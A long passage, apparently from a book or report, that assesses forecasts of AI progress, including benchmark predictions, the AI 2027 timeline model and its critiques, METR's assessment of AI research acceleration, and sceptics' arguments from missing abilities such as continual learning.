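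Assuming an S-curve misled some respondents who forecast SWE-bench Verified. They reasoned that the score had reached the steep part of the curve and would soon approach its maximum of around 90%. Separate analyses suggest that 5–10% of the problems are faulty, and the models that Epoch AI tested had together solved 87%, though no single model solved that many. RE-Bench has no 100% mark, but its estimated maximum score is about 1.82, and some people predicted higher scores.

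### Todd's scoring of 2025 and 2026

Many other forecasters still predicted far slower progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions, including his own, with the results. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

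Todd made these forecasts as a member of an expert panel and was more optimistic than most of its members. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, 23% of experts and 6% of the public thought AI would score at least 90% by the end of 2030, and it did so more than four years early.

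Respondents to the AI Digest survey predicted 40% for the end of 2025. Months later, Todd predicted only 32% for the end of 2026, although he had newer information and his forecast gave AI an extra year to improve. In this case the choice of forecasters mattered more than the date of the forecast. The survey had recruited people who followed AI closely and mostly expected rapid progress, whereas the panel's organizers had chosen prominent experts from several fields.

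Todd blames two mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and since he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also read low scores on a linear scale, treating a rise from 2% to 4% like a rise from 10% to 12%. It is closer to a rise from 10% to 20%, because both roughly double the odds. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and that his forecasts then improved.

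Correcting the scale would not have been enough. These are the projections for the end of September 2026 that a forecaster could have made from FrontierMath scores at the end of 2024 and of 2025:

| Starting score | Straight line | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, before o3 | 70% | 91% |
| 24%, with o3 | 53% | 55% |

The S-curve comes within a few points of the actual 94% if it starts from the lower score, but does hardly better than a straight line if it starts from the higher one. Both scores date from the same month, and the higher one, o3's, was more up-to-date, so a careful forecaster could easily have chosen it and made the worse forecast.

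Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen. Three of Todd's own five formal forecasts fell within his stated ranges. He is not a neutral judge, because he had argued in early 2025 that general AI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But the benchmark results don't depend on his opinion, and the misses on FrontierMath are too large to explain by his choice of examples.

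Once a benchmark is saturated, meaning that a system solves almost everything on it, the next forecast is harder because the score can't show how much further the system's ability goes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a suite of software tasks that the best models had nearly saturated. The longest task that the leading model could complete half the time was estimated at 12 hours, but the data were consistent with anything from 5 to 66 hours.

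### Whether the scores add up

The tractability premise has recently held better for single benchmarks than most forecasters expected. A decompositional argument also requires that the scores together amount to general ability. The main evidence that they do is that scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Epoch AI reports that FrontierMath and OSWorld scores correlate well with scores on the other three benchmarks in the 2025 survey, perhaps because all five depend on one underlying capability. If so, the parts of general AI should arrive close together, and a system that did well on many tests would probably also do well on untested work.

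Correlation alone can't establish that. Newer models are better at almost everything, so any two scores that rise over the years will be correlated, whatever the cause. AI companies' revenue would correlate with FrontierMath scores too. It would be more convincing if, among models released at the same time and trained at similar cost, the ones that were better at math were also better at operating a computer.

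Correlations between benchmark scores can't reveal an ability that every system lacks, a limit they share with the factor analysis of human abilities. Lasting memory may be one such ability. Scores in the 2021 contest also did not all improve at the same rate. Resistance to altered images improved more slowly than forecasters expected in the same year that the MATH score rose sharply.

Benchmarks favor work that is easy to grade. FrontierMath uses problems whose answers a computer can check. RE-Bench is supposed to measure AI research, but Epoch AI points out that its tasks are tidy, give quick feedback and rarely require doing several things at once. Real AI research can involve millions of lines of code, so a high score on RE-Bench doesn't show that an AI could take over that research.

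Murphy and colleagues asked their panel what current systems lacked. The answers included remembering things between sessions, continuing to learn after training, noticing one's own errors and coordinating with other AI systems. A test that a model finishes in one session hardly measures the first two. A list of benchmarks may leave out any of these abilities, and if it does, the completeness premise fails.

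Forecasts about practical achievements cover more of this ground but are harder to score. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra returned to her prediction that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She had thought the prediction was clearly wrong, but found the case more ambiguous when she checked.

In mathematics, the gap between tests and real work was smaller than expected. Todd had thought that solving hard problems with known answers might be quite different from having new ideas, so he gave AI a 7% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open questions, by the end of 2027. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The median expert on the panel had given a 60% chance of AI solving one, or substantially helping to,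 by 2040. These results are strong evidence that FrontierMath measured an ability that matters in real research, but weaker evidence that tests predict real work in management or medicine, where nobody can check an answer as reliably as a proof.

High benchmark scores have so far had less effect outside mathematics than one might expect. Murphy and colleagues report that people used generative AI in 4.1% of US work hours in late 2024. Todd reports that AI was assisting with 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and found no large effect on economic output or employment. Meanwhile, the best FrontierMath score had risen from 2% to 40%.

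But adoption may be slow because the systems can't do most of the work or because organizations haven't yet learned to use them, and we can't tell which from usage figures.

Revenue, by contrast, grew faster than forecast. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025. They were earning $30.4 billion, nearly five times as much as a year earlier. Epoch AI quotes the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel's remark that AI becomes more impressive as fast as the optimists predict but more useful only as fast as the sceptics predict. The revenue figures don't fit either half of that remark very well, because revenue grew faster than even an unusually optimistic group had expected.

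The same respondents predicted benchmark scores well but were less accurate about AI's consequences. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and similar weapons to "high", and OpenAI did raise it. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. In the Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no consistent relationship between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks. A good record on benchmarks is therefore little reason to trust a forecaster's date for general AI.

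Two forecasters can agree about future benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when general AI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued publicly that general AI will take several decades. A crucial difference is how much progress each thinks a high score represents toward a machine that can do everything a human worker can.

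## AI 2027: a benchmark trend plus a list of remaining gaps

Lifland had already tried to estimate that distance. In April 2025 he and four others published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario in which an AI company automates its coding in March 2027. By the end of that year the company has superintelligence, AI far better than the best people at every kind of intellectual work. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) explained the model supporting these dates separately, in *Timelines Forecast*, alongside estimates from professional forecasters at FutureSearch.

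The model forecasts a *superhuman coder*, which is much narrower than general AI. A company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many of these coders as it has research engineers. Each would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Coding here includes building experiments but not deciding which ones to run.

To get from superhuman coders to general AI, AI 2027 adds two claims: that these coders would greatly speed up AI research, and that an AI that had mastered research would soon master other fields. One author defended the second claim by saying that planning and persistence carry over between fields, but admitted that they had not yet justified it thoroughly.

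### The list of gaps

The authors' preferred method starts with RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks on which the best AI score was then about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic counted the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could achieve in eight hours per task. They then listed what a system with that score would still lack. These are their median estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 pace:

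| Gap | What the AI must learn to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Finish projects that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Work in files totaling 500,000 lines of code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback | Work from a vague description, without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
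| Specialization | Do the exact work of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Do all this 30 times as fast, in 30 times the numbers | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other | Whatever the list leaves out | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Total | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Each milestone includes all the earlier ones, so an AI has to cross the gaps in order and their durations add up.

Lifland's estimate for engineering complexity, for example, started from a guess that the larger codebases were equivalent to a fourfold increase in task size, or two doublings. At three months per doubling, that makes six months. He halved this to three months because nothing else about the tasks would get harder, then allowed for a sixfold error in either direction.

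The "other" row is an unusual attempt to quantify the possible error in the completeness premise. The forecasters added time for missing parts, about 13% of the total in Lifland's case and 20% in FutureSearch's, but nobody had any data for choosing those percentages.

### One run of the model

Suppose RE-Bench saturates at the end of 2026, near the middle of Lifland's range. Adding 42.5 months gives July 2030. But the model also assumes that AI speeds up AI research along the way. Lifland's central estimates were that algorithms would improve about 1.17 times as fast as in 2024 when RE-Bench saturated, and 8.5 times as fast once superhuman coders existed. In between, the speed $v$ rises exponentially with the fraction $f$ of the gaps already crossed. Algorithms account for half of AI progress and computing power, which does not speed up, for the other half, so the overall speed is $(1+v)/2$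 and the crossing takes

$$42.5\int_0^1 \frac{2}{1+v(f)}\,df \approx 22 \text{ months}, \qquad v(f)=1.17\left(\frac{8.5}{1.17}\right)^{f}.$$

That brings the date forward to October 2028. Companies have new models for a month or so before the public does, so the first superhuman coder would exist inside a company by about September. The full simulation, which repeatedly drew each input from a range, gave a median date of December 2028.

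The acceleration removes nearly half of the crossing time in this run, so the forecast depends on it as much as on the gaps.

### Extending time horizons

The simpler method extends a single trend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds 50% of the time. Its 80% horizon is about a fifth as long.

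In early 2025 the longest 80% horizon was 15 minutes. METR had found that horizons doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025, but every 3.5 months from 2024 on. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic put the horizon a superhuman coder needs at a month and a half of work, while Lifland put it at ten years, partly because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones.

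They also had to choose the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance that every doubling takes equally long, 45% that each takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% that each takes 10% longer. Before any allowance for AI speeding up research, the first two shapes give these waiting times:

| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Equal doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
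| 1.5 work-months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 work-years (Lifland) | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 million work-years | 33 | 148 months | 44 months |

The medians from both methods, and the forecasters' overall judgments, were:

| Superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | 2027 | 2027 | Not estimated |
| RE-Bench and gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
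| Everything considered | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

So 2027 was the most likely year rather than the median. The ranges were also very wide, with Lifland's 80% range from the gap method running from 2025 to after 2050. If no superhuman coder appears in 2027, that will be evidence against the scenario but only weak evidence against the model.

### The dispute over the curve

In June 2025 a computational physicist published a long critique of the model and its code. The main target was the curve with shrinking doublings. Its waiting times form a geometric series with a finite sum:

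$$4.5\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \cdots) = \frac{4.5}{0.1} = 45 \text{ months}.$$

The time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whatever its starting value, so the million-year row in the table adds only seven months to Lifland's ten-year row. A critic changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 billionths of a second and found that the simulation's forecast still peaked in 2026, though its median moved to 2035. The critic also fitted two curves to METR's eleven data points about equally well. By 2030, one curve gave an infinite horizon and the other gave a horizon of a few months.

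Lifland and Kokotajlo defended the assumption that AI's time horizon could grow faster than exponentially. They argued that this must happen at some point, because an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length effectively has an unlimited horizon. They also argued that long tasks depend mostly on a few general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, which an AI uses repeatedly, so going from one year to two should take less new ability than going from one minute to two. They concluded that they should have given faster-than-exponential growth more than a 45% chance.

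Their argument supports some eventual acceleration, but it doesn't show that the acceleration had begun by 2025 or that 10% was the right rate. The original model included no uncertainty about that rate.

Other criticisms led to corrections. When run backward, the code implied that AI progress was already 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although Jurkovic had put the benefit from AI at 3–30%. This was due to a bug, and fixing it made Lifland's median from the time-horizon method nine months later. A widely shared graph of the forecast also did not come from the model. The corrections, along with changes suggested by another critic and a few by the authors themselves, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The authors paid each of the two critics $500.

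The forecasters rejected the physicist's conclusion that nobody should base life decisions on such a model. They replied that someone deciding whether to start law school has to assume something about AI, and that a flawed model combined with judgment is better than judgment alone. That is a fair defense of modeling, but a model whose median moves by more than two years after a few months of outside checking shouldn't carry much weight in the decision.

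### Guesses in series

For much of its length, the gap method replaces the infinite curve with a chain of estimates. The physicist objected that these were guesses about a technology that did not exist, so nobody could check them. Even the first estimate had less support than it appeared to. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted an S-curve to RE-Bench scores and got saturation in 2026, but the simulation never used that result. Each forecaster entered a personal range instead, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The curve also needed an assumed maximum score of about 2.0, because the scores alone implied that progress was nearly over.

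Adding up the medians in the table also gives too short a total, an error the simulation avoided. Lifland's estimate for the feedback gap has a median of 6 months but a 10% chance of exceeding 45 months, so its mean is about 21 months. When gaps are skewed like this, the median of their total is longer than the sum of their medians, unless they all turn out long or short together.

Another critic said that whenever AI has crossed the gaps people listed, they have discovered more. Someone replied that earlier benchmarks had been much further from the goal, but conceded that people had once thought chess required general intelligence. A similar objection was that complex projects nearly always overrun. An AI 2027 author answered that three years earlier his median for general AI had been around 2060, and that allowing for overruns would have made him more wrong. He was right about his record,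 but it shows only that he had been too cautious about AI as a whole, not that a list of gaps is likely to be complete.

### Amdahl's law

A further objection concerned the acceleration. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the benefit of speeding up only part of a process. If a fraction $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times as fast, the whole becomes

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

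times as fast. Take a ten-week research project with six weeks of coding. If AI does the coding 30 times as fast, those six weeks shrink to a fifth of a week and the project takes 4.2 weeks, so it goes 2.4 times as fast. Infinitely fast coding would raise that only to 2.5, because four weeks of other work remain.

Lifland's estimate that superhuman coders would make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast looks high by this standard. Coding would have to make up 91% of the work for faster coding alone to have that effect. AI 2027 also forecast that a later "superintelligent AI researcher" would speed up research 250-fold, which is impossible if even 0.4% of the work stays at human speed.

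Defenders replied that the later milestones already cover everything researchers do, so no slow human step is left. The critic who had raised Amdahl's law accepted this and said he had misunderstood how broad the milestones were. But broader milestones are harder to reach, so his doubt was now about how long reaching them would take, not how large the speedup would be. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first superhuman coder to choose experiments at least as well as a typical researcher at a leading company, though their definition didn't require it.

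Computing power could still be a bottleneck even then, because an experiment that needs a thousand chips for a week needs them even if an AI designed it. One defender thought that choosing better experiments could make the same chips more than 100 times as useful. He based this on a guess that the best employee at an AI company uses computing power about ten times as effectively as the median employee, and he extrapolated that difference far beyond the human range.

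### How 2025 compared with the scenario

Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade their scenario because it contained dated numbers. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace.

| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
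| A company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | A typical run of the model that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027 | 1.04 times the predicted pace |

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories before averaging. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, but seven of them concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule.

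The worst result was for how much AI sped up the companies' own software research. A critic noted that, by the authors' estimate, the speedup was only 17% of what they had predicted. The authors attributed this mainly to having overestimated the speedup at the start. The scenario's later dates depend on this number more than on any other in the list. By August 2026, with more data, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, put overall progress at 70–90% of the predicted pace.

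### The revised model

In December 2025 the group replaced its model. The new target was an *automated coder*, an AI so useful for coding that a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's median forecast for this target had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 by April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

By August the group had come to distrust time horizons, since nobody knew which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. It added two other measures, AI company revenue and coding *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. A simple version of the uplift forecast needs three numbers. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the uplift of an automated coder at 20, and the doubling time of the excess over 1 at five months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19,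 so the wait is

$$5 \times \log_2 19 \approx 21 \text{ months},$$

which gives May 2028. This depends heavily on current uplift, which is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from a METR study that METR itself thought biased downward, as roughly a lower bound. Starting there instead would add almost two years.

All three measures gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be more confident. Lenat's four estimates of how many concepts a person knows also agreed with each other, and in both cases each calculation included a guessed number. The group admitted that it might have been unconsciously biased when choosing its numbers.

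Three months later the forecasts changed again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. This is a harder target than an automated coder, because a company would rather lose all its human researchers than such a system. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They changed their minds mainly because of an investigation at Anthropic.

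### AI research by AI in 2026

METR sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff had found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the public findings. On well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Including models from every developer lowered the estimated speedup from 1.9 to 1.4 times.

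Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Even their most aggressive forecast, made in August, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. The model's dates had at first been too early, but it now underestimated the AI speedup, its most important quantity. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. One doubling of the pace is not enough to tell whether another will follow.

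Time horizons at first grew about as fast as the 2025 model had assumed. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that they doubled around every 135 days (4.4 months) in 2025 up to August, compared with about every 185 days in 2024.

At the model's steady rate of one doubling every 4.5 months, the 80% horizon would reach Jurkovic's requirement at the end of 2028 and Lifland's in spring 2031. A superhuman coder would therefore arrive in 2027 only if the horizon doubled faster or the requirement were lower than either forecaster's.

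Other evidence suggests that the feedback gap was larger than Lifland thought. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons are about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's suite. Its author had expected a factor of about 4. A factor of 20 is more than four doublings, which would take about 19 months at the pace Greenblatt found for 2025. That is closer to FutureSearch's estimate of 18 months than to Lifland's 6. The comparison is loose, because METR's tasks are also easier to check than most real work.

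METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding. The models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

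Anthropic has published a graph showing the share of its research and development tasks at different levels of automation. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated that trend to a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. Extrapolating self-reported productivity gains instead gave mid-2028. Neither calculation includes further speedup from automation, which would make the dates earlier, but the forecasters warn that self-reports may be too optimistic.

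AI could have produced the speedup at Anthropic even if its judgment is poor. By Amdahl's law, research goes 1.7 times as fast if AI saves 41% of the time it used to take, and AI could save that much through coding alone while people still choose the questions and judge the answers. But if choosing and judging took up a third of the original time, and AI can't do them, research can never go more than three times as fast.

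## Arguments that general AI is far because a part is missing

Many sceptics argue that general AI is far off because it needs something that nobody can yet supply. Like optimists, they split the problem into parts. Some list steps that must all succeed and multiply their probabilities, while others name an ability that current systems lack, such as good judgment.

### Ten steps to 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) multiplies the probabilities in a detailed list of steps, each assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI, wrote it for an Open Philanthropy contest on beliefs about AI. The contest asked about AI that could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They took this to mean AI that costs at most $25 an hour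 and is already in large-scale use by 2043.

| Step | Probability | Share of the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing the algorithms | 60% | 9% |
| Training AI on tasks faster than people learn them | 40% | 17% |
| Running the equivalent of one person for under $25 an hour | 16% | 33% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 9% |
| A huge expansion of chip and power production | 46% | 14% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 6% |
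| No derailment by delays that AI itself causes | 90% | 2% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 6% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 2% |
| No derailment by economic depression | 95% | 1% |

The product is 0.3996%, which they round to 0.4%. The right-hand column shows how much each step contributes to the reduction from 100%, on a logarithmic scale because the probabilities are multiplied. Running costs account for a third of the reduction, and running costs, learning speed and chip production together account for nearly two thirds. Wars, pandemics and the other derailments matter much less, and without any of them the forecast would still be only 1.1%.

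The cost step depends on an estimate that the brain performs $10^{20}$ to $10^{21}$ operations per second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's figure. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for AI needing far more or far less computation than a brain. But they put 2023 hardware at about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain, and expected no more than a hundredfold improvement in 15 years. One critic replied that, by the brain estimate, matching human vision should take millions of times more computation than anyone had used, yet neural networks already matched people on many visual tests. One co-author said he could accept a somewhat lower figure for the brain, which would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16% and raise the total to at most 0.9%.

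Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set a target far stricter than general AI. It includes physical work, so their list of steps includes robots. It excludes a machine as intelligent as a person that writes well-cited scientific papers but costs too much to run. The step closest to general AI is inventing the algorithms, which they gave a 60% chance. Using the same list with a deadline of 2100, they estimated a 41% chance of meeting the whole target. The headline figure is therefore not evidence that they thought general AI itself was far off.

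They went no higher than 60% because easier problems had proved hard to solve. They collected 31 forecasts of self-driving cars going back to 1940, including one by Herbert Simon, and judged 27 too optimistic; the target dates of the other four had not yet arrived. They doubted that AI would necessarily drive as well and as cheaply as people even by 2043. By 2025 Waymo's driverless cars were carrying paying passengers in several American cities, so that doubt looks too strong, at least about quality.

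### The multiple-stage fallacy

Readers of the paper raised an objection that Yudkowsky had named the multiple-stage fallacy. The online entry *multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump at most a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, because Trump had to pass six stages and had at best a 50% chance at each. By late March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 75%. Passing four stages was strong evidence that Trump was a better candidate than Silver had thought. When Silver first estimated the chances for the last two stages, he should have assumed that Trump had already passed the first four.

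People find this hard to do for events they have only imagined. They also tend to avoid probabilities close to 100%, so longer lists produce lower estimates. If the right probability for each of ten steps is 99%, the combined probability is about 90%, but a cautious forecaster who enters 90% for each step gets about 35%. A list may also treat a step as necessary when there is a way around it.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated these points. They admitted that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds" and asked whether their framework was a trick. They answered that their steps were general enough to cover any algorithm or design, as long as it runs on semiconductor chips. They had also estimated each probability assuming the earlier steps had succeeded. They thought a world with working AI would build chip factories much faster than today's world does, but would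 also be more likely to regulate AI or go to war over it. Their 41% estimate for 2100 also showed that the list could produce a high number.

That deals with independence fairly well, but less well with alternative routes, because several of the steps can make up for one another. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips that AI needs, and cheaper chips compensate for clumsy algorithms. Suppose success requires that five independent quantities add up to more than zero, and each is equally likely to be positive or negative by the same amounts. The total is positive half the time. All five are positive only

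$$0.5^5 \approx 3\%$$

of the time. A forecaster who requires every one of them to be positive will report 3% for something that has a 50% chance. Using conditional probabilities doesn't help, because they correctly calculate the chance of the wrong event.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders avoided part of this problem by combining software and hardware within the cost step. But they list war and regulation only as ways to fail. No step allows for the possibility that a government might spend heavily on AI because it fears a rival.

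An appendix defends the 0.4% estimate differently, by listing 20 futures without transformative AI and 2 with it, which suggests a starting guess of 9% for transformative AI. The appendix concedes that someone who listed 20 futures with it and 2 without would start from 91%, so the count doesn't support either side.

Multiplying stages also has defenders. The blogger jefftk had used the method to estimate the chance that future doctors could revive people frozen after death, and Yudkowsky called the result an egregious example of the fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), jefftk replied that he had used conditional probabilities throughout and that two alleged failures were too few to condemn a method. He also pointed out that businesses routinely multiply stages to predict how many people who see an offer will buy, and that this works better than guessing the total. But a business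 can measure each stage on thousands of customers, and there is no way to measure how often civilizations invent the algorithms for general AI.

### Abilities that neural networks were said to lack

An argument from a missing ability depends on three claims: current systems lack the ability, general AI requires it, and it won't arrive soon. Sceptics usually have good evidence that the ability is missing. They often treat this as evidence that it will stay missing, as Dreyfus did with chess.

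In 2018 Gary Marcus listed ten limits of deep learning, the training of large neural networks. He argued that deep learning would need to be combined with other methods to reach general AI, but he gave no date for it. The table includes two of his ten points and three abilities that other researchers turned into tests.

| Ability | Who named it, and when | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | Hector Levesque's Winograd test, 2011 | Language models passed 90% by 2019 |
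| Drawing inferences from ordinary text | Marcus, 2018 | Routine for language models by the early 2020s |
| Finding a new rule from a few examples | François Chollet's ARC puzzles, 2019 | 76% in December 2024, 98.5% in 2026 |
| Learning an unfamiliar game without instructions | The ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026 | From under 1% to almost 100% within eight months |
| Learning from as little data as people do | Marcus, 2018 | Not achieved in training |

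Marcus illustrated inference with the difference between "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary". A system can't predict what will happen next without identifying who is leaving whom. Language models learned such distinctions by predicting words in very large amounts of text, with no separate component for reasoning about promises.

The ARC puzzles are the best-documented case. Each one shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the original private set. OpenAI's o3 scored 76% by writing out long chains of reasoning before it answered. A harder second version followed in 2025, and each of its puzzles had been solved by at least two members of the public. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best competition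 entry scored 24% in 2025 and 91% in 2026.

Faisal gives part of the credit to symbolic reasoning, which fits Marcus's view that neural networks are not enough on their own. But ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, also lists general-purpose models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scoring above 90% on the second version.

In the third version, ARC-AGI-3, AI systems play simple video games and have to discover the rules and the goal themselves. Every leading model scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026 (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%*). In May, the two models in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* still scored only 0.43% and 0.18%. GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% by early September, and models from three companies scored between 97% and 100% in November.

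Models seemed to lack the ability partly because the standard test setup discarded their private reasoning between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep that reasoning and compress older material. With these settings, the model finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. A similar change raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%. GPT-6.2's 100% also needed a special setup, so it isn't directly comparable with the scores from March.

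The time AI takes to beat a new test has shrunk from eight years for the Winograd pairs to eight months for the games. However, test designers choose tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI, so a new test always starts with low scores, which give little idea of how long it will last.

Sceptics were also right that passing one test has not meant having the ability that the next one measures. On ARC Prize's leaderboard, the model Inkling 2 Small scores 96.5% on the original puzzles and 81.7% on the second version, but 2.55% on the games. It would have been badly wrong to conclude from its puzzle scores that it could learn new rules in general.

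### What current systems still lack

Sceptics now mostly cite continual learning, data efficiency and reliability as the missing parts. These are broader and harder to test than a single puzzle, which may be one reason sceptics still cite them.

*Continual learning.* A model's weights, the numbers set during training, normally stay fixed once a company releases it. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, call this a kind of amnesia, because the model resets with every new session. Developers get around this with search tools and long context windows (the text a model can use at once). The ARC games show that such workarounds can achieve a great deal within one task, but not that they let a model learn a job over several months. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that long context windows are expensive, overload the model's attention and fail when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated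 experience.

*Data efficiency.* A child hears perhaps 100 million words before adolescence, while large language models train on trillions, so Marcus's complaint still stands by that measure. But a trained model can now learn a new task from little experience. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that, on the game levels it completed, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to carry out a solution. This excludes the levels it failed, where it may have learned much less efficiently. People also bring years of experience to a new game, so the fairest comparison would include what each side learned beforehand, and the model would do far worse than people on it.

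*Reliability.* Khoja and Hiscott report that in 2025 GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions on a test of obscure facts. Anthropic's models did so much less often, which suggests that the problem is not built into the technology. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of computer work in which several agents can get in each other's way, the best model tested, Claude Opus 5, had a mean score of 64% but passed only 25% of the tasks. A gap of that size would be expected if tasks have several requirements, since a model that meets each of three independent requirements 64% of the time meets all three only 26% of the time. The test did not include GPT-6 or the latest Claude models, which may do better.

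None of this shows that the three abilities will take long to develop. Researchers at the large companies are working on all of them, and models went from doing very badly on the games in the ARC test to solving nearly all of them while people were still publishing explanations of why models failed.

### The ten-ability scorecard

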